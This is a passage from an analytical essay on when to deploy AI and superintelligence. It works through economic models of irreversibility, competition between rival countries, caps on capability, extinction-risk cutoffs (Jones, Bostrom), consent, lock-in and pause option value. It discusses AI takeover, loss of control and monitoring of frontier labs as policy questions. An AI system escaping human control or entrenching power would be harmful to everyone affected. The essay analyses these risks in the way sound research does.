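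The guarantee requires even a company with good private evidence that AI is safe to keep to the cap, and society loses the benefits in the meantime. The cap protects against the worst case but may not give the best result on average. How well it works also depends on what the regulator knows, and a regulator that learns slowly will set a limit that is too loose or too tight for a long time.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second point is evidence for learning by doing, but the first is weaker, because a risk that caused no harm may still have been a bad one to take. Supporters of the pause would need to say what people would have learned in those six months, and critics would need to show that the benefits lost by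 waiting were worth more than that knowledge.

### Can a society stop using AI?

Irreversibility is an assumption in all three models, and Acemoglu and Lensman's example relies on a guess that half of sectors cannot switch back. The evidence from cases so far is mixed. Experienced doctors in Norway did about as well after losing their detection software as they had before getting it, but the Pentagon replaced one AI supplier only by relying on others.

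*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to think that adopting AI across a whole society would be much harder to undo than adopting it in one hospital. It argues that governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions can prosper while giving less weight to what people want.

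No single step in this process looks like a decision to give up control. A company replaces some staff because AI is cheaper. The government then draws more of its revenue from AI businesses and less from wages, so it has more reason to listen to those businesses. The businesses can also pay for lobbying and for media that make further automation seem natural. People may still vote and own property, but they have less bargaining power to defend their rights. By the time most people want to reverse course, the institutions needed to do so may have little reason to act. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become permanent even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

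One reply is that people's influence does not depend only on their being useful. Pensioners do little paid work in most democracies, yet governments compete for their votes. Citizens could also use AI to monitor officials, understand legislation and organise, which might give them more influence. If AI systems faithfully serve the people who use them, those people can ask the systems to warn them before they lose control.

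This reply shows that disempowerment is not inevitable, but it relies on political rights that people won when states needed their labour and military service. Pensioners also share a political system with millions of workers whom the government cannot ignore. Nobody has seen how well such rights hold up when states need hardly anyone's work or service, so the historical evidence is thin on both sides. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more convincing about the direction of change than about whether it would become irreversible.

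If they are right about the direction, AI becomes harder to reverse as adoption grows, as synthetic fertiliser did, whereas the models treat irreversibility as fixed. If the country in the example can stop using AI as long as no more than half of its economy depends on it, the best plan is to adopt AI in exactly half and stay there until the news arrives. This plan is worth 9 if the news comes with time and 6 if it comes only through use, better than anything the country can achieve with irreversible adoption. If half turns out to be too much, these values fall to 6 and 4.5.

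In practice, a society gets no automatic warning when its dependence on AI becomes irreversible. A government could look for signs by testing whether an agency can still do its job during a planned month without AI, or by tracking what share of public revenue still comes from taxes on wages.

### Waiting while rivals adopt

These models all omit the possibility that a country or company loses ground to a rival while it waits. Tewari deliberately leaves out strategic competition to isolate the question of timing. Competition can make the best pace of deployment faster or slower, depending on who suffers the harm and who learns from it.

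Suppose two countries face the irreversible gamble above and can learn whether AI is safe simply by waiting. If each country's AI harms only that country, the value of waiting stays at 8 even when a rival adopts AI, and a country that waits can adopt it later if it proves safe. The harm to students' learning may be confined to the adopting country in this way.

Now suppose that half of the harm crosses borders, as it might with cyberattacks or disinformation. If AI is harmful, each country that adopts it does damage of 20 per period to itself and 20 to the other. The values for the two countries are:

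| | Country B waits | Country B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A waits** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| **Country A adopts** | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over checking AI's answers. Both countries adopt and get 4, although each would have got 8 if both had waited. A country that waits alone keeps the option to adopt later, but it avoids only half the damage, the half that its own adoption would have done to it.

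That result doesn't require the countries to compete for markets or military power. The temptation to adopt is stronger if the first to do so also takes customers or gains a military advantage. An agreement could give both countries 8, but only if each can check that the other is complying, because a country that cheats gets 12. The 2023 letter was therefore right to ask for a pause that was verifiable and included every leading developer.

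But a rival can also make waiting more attractive. If people can learn about AI only by using it, a country that waits can learn from another country's use. For a harm that stays within borders, full adoption elsewhere raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8, because the waiting country can find out whether the harm occurs without suffering it. Britain could watch what happens in American schools before changing its own. However, every country may wait for another to go first. The lesson may also not transfer, since a harm that depends on local schools or politics may look different abroad.

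The argument that rivals will deploy AI anyway is strongest where the harm crosses borders and the first to adopt keeps a lasting advantage. An agreement between rivals would also be most valuable in those cases. The argument is weak for a hospital or school system that can copy a successful rollout two years later.

### What a cap would measure

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. A regulator also has to choose what to limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model covers both the development and the deployment of a technology, but for AI these need different measures.

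A government can count how many companies or public bodies use AI, but that count is a poor measure of how much they depend on it. The most direct measure of AI development is what the models can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours.

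At that pace, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. A regulator that revised its cap once a year would have to either stop progress for months at a time or set a limit so high that it had little effect at first. Measurement also becomes harder, because someone has to do a task to check how long it takes a person. A tenfold increase from 27 hours would mean tasks of almost seven working weeks.

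Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, because the limit rises with evidence instead of on a fixed date.

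Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published the company's loss figures in response. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under a limit on loss while making its models considerably more capable.

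A third approach is to measure the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors it might be about to reach the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company already has.

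Her reading relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also shows how hard it is for outsiders to monitor a cap. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Inspectors could probably monitor a cap from inside a company, but the public and rival companies would have to trust the inspectors.

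Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give several outside organisations the kind of internal access that its own risk assessors have. These measures would make a cap easier to check, although each company still decides for itself what to disclose.

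Limiting development would preserve more of the estimated gain from AI than limiting adoption would. The British estimate of £120 billion assumes no significant improvement in AI, so a cap on new capabilities would leave that gain largely intact as long as people could keep adopting existing models. They would also keep learning from using those models. The cap would give up whatever more capable models could add, such as faster medical research, which the estimate does not include. A cap on adoption would give up part of the £120 billion and do little to slow AI research inside the companies that build the models.

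## Whether to build superintelligence soon: large gains against a permanent loss

A cap on AI development would matter most if it delayed superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Such a system might cure most diseases and make everyone much richer. But many AI researchers fear that people could lose control of it and that it might kill everyone. No amount of spending could undo that, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. In the adopt-now rule, the exit cost *K* would be prohibitive, and the harm *H* would include everything people had to lose.

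### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but brings a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. People choose how many years to use it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger come at once, and that survivors enjoy their higher consumption for ever.

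The answer depends on how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. Jones uses the usual American estimates of the value of a life to put a year of life at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's American average. On this scale, death has a value of 0 and a year of life today has a value of 6.

Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount. A year of life is then worth 6 + ln *c*. Another year of AI adds 0.1 to this and brings a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it, so people should continue as long as

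0.01 × (6 + ln *c*) < 0.1.

People with these preferences stop when ln *c* reaches 4, when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. They should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Logarithmic welfare implies a relative risk aversion of one. If risk aversion is two, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which also equals 6 today but can never exceed 7, however rich people become. They should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk is about 4 per cent. If risk aversion is three, they should stop after two and a half years, when the total risk is about 2 per cent.

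The result is just as sensitive to the assumed risk of extinction. If each year of AI brings a 2 per cent risk, even people with logarithmic welfare should never start, because they would lose 0.12 units of welfare on average to gain 0.1. Jones says he made up both the 1 and 2 per cent figures.

Rich and poor people would also disagree about how much risk to accept. With a risk aversion of two, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half times their yearly consumption. That person would still gain from using AI at a risk of 2 per cent a year.

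### A cutoff worked in full

Jones's second model has a single chance of extinction, δ, when people adopt AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year for ever instead of 2 per cent. Take a risk aversion of two, and let each year's welfare count for 2 per cent less than the year before. Half of this discount reflects impatience, adjusted for births, and half reflects a death rate of 1 per cent a year. Without AI, total welfare is

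7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

The 350 is what the future would be worth if everyone had unlimited consumption, and the 25 is the shortfall, which shrinks as people get richer. With AI it shrinks faster, and the total is

7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.

Adopting AI is right if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, which means δ must be below 4.9 per cent. Even AI that immediately gave everyone infinite consumption would be worth only 350, which would raise the cutoff to 7.1 per cent.

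If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the total rises to 458 and the cutoff to 29 per cent. Most of the increase comes from the longer lives, since halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 per cent.

| Relative risk aversion | Cutoff with 10% growth | With 10% growth and half the death rate | With infinite consumption |
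|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26% | 2.6% |

Extra consumption matters less and less to people who already have plenty, but extra years of life do not lose value in this way. As Jones puts it, longer lives and extinction are "in the same units".

These cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. The adopt-now rule compares adopting now with adopting later, which often gives a different answer. For example, if risk aversion is two and the death rate is halved, a launch at a risk of 10 per cent is far below the cutoff of 29 per cent, but waiting ten years would be slightly better if it cut the risk to 5 per cent. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while people can still lower the risk.

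Spending may also lower the existential risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. He ran 10 million simulations in which the risk without any spending lay between 0 and 2 per cent and the effectiveness of spending varied widely. On average, the best amount to spend was 8 per cent of output, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

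### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for everyone now alive. He leaves out future people, though he became known for arguing that preventing human extinction should be a priority because so many people could live in the future. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

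He first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

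(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if *x* is below 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent is a break-even point, not an estimate of the danger. At that risk, a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 years people already have. The break-even point is this high almost entirely because of the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, it would be 33 per cent.

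Bostrom's and Jones's calculations also treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. The two are the same from one person's point of view. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would justify lower cutoffs.

### How long to wait

If safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, the better question is how long to wait. Suppose an immediate launch has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and 2.5 people in 100 die of other causes each year. After a year the risk is 45 per cent, so waiting saves 5 people in 100. It loses about 1, because half of those who died during the year would have survived an immediate launch, so the wait is worthwhile. When the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, another year would save about 2 people in 100 and lose as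 many, so it is time to launch.

Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay, which produces these results:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, launching can be the best choice even at a 50 per cent risk of extinction if research makes little progress, because the main effect of waiting would be more deaths before the launch. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow or moderate.

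Discounting the future usually lengthens the best delay, because the centuries people might gain count for less relative to the decades they already expect. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to zero, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With the same discount rate and yearly fall in risk, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 34 per cent, because waiting would make people more likely to reach that life.

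The best date also depends on age. People with about 10 years left should want to launch immediately at a 20 per cent risk, while people with 60 years left should prefer to wait four years. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose. He rejects the opposing view that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, which would favour the young and a longer delay. He argues that life seems complete by old age mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

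### Fast development, then a pause

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the years before anyone can build superintelligence from the time between building it and deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly and use it to help them, and then to slow as they run out of easier problems.

Suppose launching on the day the system is ready has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, six months of testing would halve that risk, and the remaining risk would then fall by a tenth each year. On average, the six months would save 10 people in 100 and lose about 1. Waiting another year would save 1 more and lose more than 2, so the best pause is six months. In many of Bostrom's scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and it is often worth having a system ready to launch sooner than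 the world otherwise would.

In another version, developers learn from safety tests how dangerous the system is. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date in advance. This helps only if the people in charge would hold back after a failure.

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and the possible moral status of AI systems, and it treats the launch as a single event whose date somebody can choose. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early could discredit later ones. Developers might move to secret or military projects, or chips might keep improving so that AI advanced abruptly when the pause ended.

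### Leaving out future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive now. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that it should hurry if a particular moral assumption holds.

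The paper states that assumption in its abstract and explains it early on, and examining one moral view at a time is a reasonable way to study a hard question. But the abstract opens with the comparison to surgery, without that qualification, and a reader who remembers only the comparison will come away with a much stronger conclusion than the models support.

There is a serious case for counting only existing people, because someone who never comes into existence does not miss anything, whereas a person who dies of cancer next year loses a great deal. But existing people also care about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom thinks their concern for living relatives roughly cancels out, because people love both their grandparents and their grandchildren. Concern for humanity's survival does not cancel out, since it always favours a safer launch.

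Governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations, so people may give the future little weight. Even a small weight makes it best to wait much longer before launching superintelligence. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, they should wait almost 11 years instead of 8 months, which makes the risk at launch 6 per cent instead of 19.

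At the other extreme is the view that only humanity's survival counts. On this view, deaths from old age are no reason to hurry, but a war or a pandemic could still cause extinction during the delay. A model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, weighs such dangers against the decline in AI risk as the delay continues. If the risk of extinction from these other dangers is 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay in the same example is 29 years.

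| Assumption | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count, with 40 years left on average | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, with future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 15% |
| The same discount, and life after the launch is twice as good | None | 20% |
| No discount, but other medicine gives people 100 years | 8.6 years | 8% |
| No discount, and people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for humanity's survival | 11 years | 6% |
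| Only humanity's survival counts | 29 years | 1% |

Every row has the same initial risk and the same rate of safety progress, so two people who agree on both can still disagree by decades about when to launch the technology.

However, counting future people can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of two, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI does not extend lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every future generation would also live longer. That result depends on medicine never improving without AI. If people could adopt AI safely a century later, nearly all those future generations would get the longer lives anyway, so there would be little reason to take such a risk now.

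### Consent

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that would probably lengthen the patient's life. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks launching superintelligence should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone being killed in return for a chance to live for a thousand years.

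A supporter of an early launch could reply that people dying of incurable diseases have not consented to a delay either. This is a fair point about the harm of delay, but it does not make the two choices morally equivalent. Most people think exposing someone to a new danger needs stronger justification than failing to rescue them from an old one. A launch would also expose everyone at once, including those who would rather live an ordinary life span than take the risk.

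If most people would refuse the gamble of building superintelligence after thinking about it carefully, Bostrom's calculation leaves out something they value. Häggström calls it paternalism to launch anyway on the grounds that people misunderstand their own interests. A vote can't be meaningful when expert estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty, but governments could at least require public approval before a launch.

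### Who would get the longer lives

The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would deliver very long lives and that everyone would receive them. Suppose only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and everyone else lived as long as before. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77 per cent. Yet nine people in ten would face a risk of death and gain no extra years. The disagreement between them and the people who stood to gain would matter most in politics, and the average does not show it.

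Bostrom also mentions that people might survive an unsuccessful launch, which he gives as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of losing control of AI. But survivors could be worse off than if they had died if they were permanently controlled by a hostile system, or by a few people who commanded it. His models don't include any outcome worse than death.

Medicine may also improve without superintelligence, perhaps with help from less capable AI, and Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. As the table shows, if other advances raised the average remaining life from 40 to 100 years, the best delay would grow from 8 months to almost 9 years. His main calculations assume no such advance, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely one is. Research on ageing is therefore valuable for another reason, since any success would reduce what people lose by waiting for safer AI.

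### Whether a pause can come so late

Bostrom's advice depends on someone being able to stop at the last moment, when the system is ready and its developers have the most to gain from using it. He thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any such lead would last only a few months. A pause of a year or more would probably need government involvement, and if American and Chinese companies were level, it would need the involvement of both governments.

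Those governments would have to agree on inspections and on what counts as a dangerous system before the time came to pause. Fast development leaves them less time to agree, so the planned pause could easily never happen.

The advice to pause just before deployment makes sense whether one cares about people now alive or about humanity's survival, provided that safety research is most productive then. The advice to hurry until that point rests mainly on the deaths that would occur during a delay, so someone who gives more weight to future generations can reject it and still support the pause.

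### When early choices last

Outcomes other than extinction could also close off later choices. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could let a set of values or a government last indefinitely. They use "lock-in" in a different sense from the lock-in of a keyboard or a railway gauge. They call a feature of society locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain, even if the people in charge are able to change it but do not want to.

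The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a government that dominates the world wants to preserve its constitution for ever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and gives it control over the AI systems that run the army and the police. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that nobody can destroy them all, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goals.

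Past dictatorships ended partly because dictators died and their successors wanted something else. MacAskill points out that advanced technology could remove this limit by letting rulers live indefinitely or choose the values of the beings that come after them. It could also make rebellions and unwelcome surprises much rarer.

A government would not need all these powers at the start. It could use ten years in office to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The argument works only if the risk of losing power falls with each extension. If a regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period and this chance halves each time after that, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the chance stays at 10 per cent, the regime has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and will eventually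 fall.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty in how good the long-run future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgment that no data could confirm. No known government has lasted even a few thousand years unchanged, although none had the technology he describes. Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The mechanisms for lock-in are plausible enough to take seriously, but any estimate of its probability is little more than a guess.

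If lock-in is possible, the Bostrom and Jones models omit an important kind of failure. A launch could kill nobody, extend everyone's life and still give permanent power to whoever controlled the system. Safety research that makes AI obey its owners would not help prevent this, and might make it easier.

### When delay is the permanent choice

In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), which is about strategy for the effective altruism movement, Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel argue that when uncertainty is high, there is often reason to avoid or postpone decisions that are hard to reverse. MichaelA (2023) gives the usual reasoning in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, which is that the action can't be undone, but people who hold back can still take it later. With superintelligence, people who hold back may not be able to build it later.

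A pause might become permanent without anyone intending it, because each time the launch date arrived, people might prefer to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A worldwide ban would need an authority strong enough to find and stop secret projects, and that authority could become the lasting dictatorship that MacAskill fears. A more limited ban might leave superintelligence to the governments least willing to cooperate.

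The possibility of a permanent ban brings back the long-run gain, *G*, which drops out of the adopt-now rule only because people who wait can still collect it. Suppose launching now has a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity, and a pause would cut this to 5 per cent. Let a good future with superintelligence be worth 1, and let *w* be the chance that the pause becomes permanent. If a future without superintelligence would be worth half as much, pausing is better when

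(1 − *w*) × 0.95 + *w* × 0.5 > 0.8,

which is true if *w* is below one third. If that future would be worth almost nothing, *w* has to be below 16 per cent. If it would be worth at least four fifths as much, pausing is better whatever *w* is.

People who think humanity could flourish without superintelligence have little to fear from a pause that lasts too long, unless the authority enforcing it becomes oppressive. But anyone who thinks almost everything of value depends on superintelligence should care a great deal about how a pause ends. They could support one that expires on a fixed date unless governments renew it, though it might expire before researchers have made superintelligence safe.
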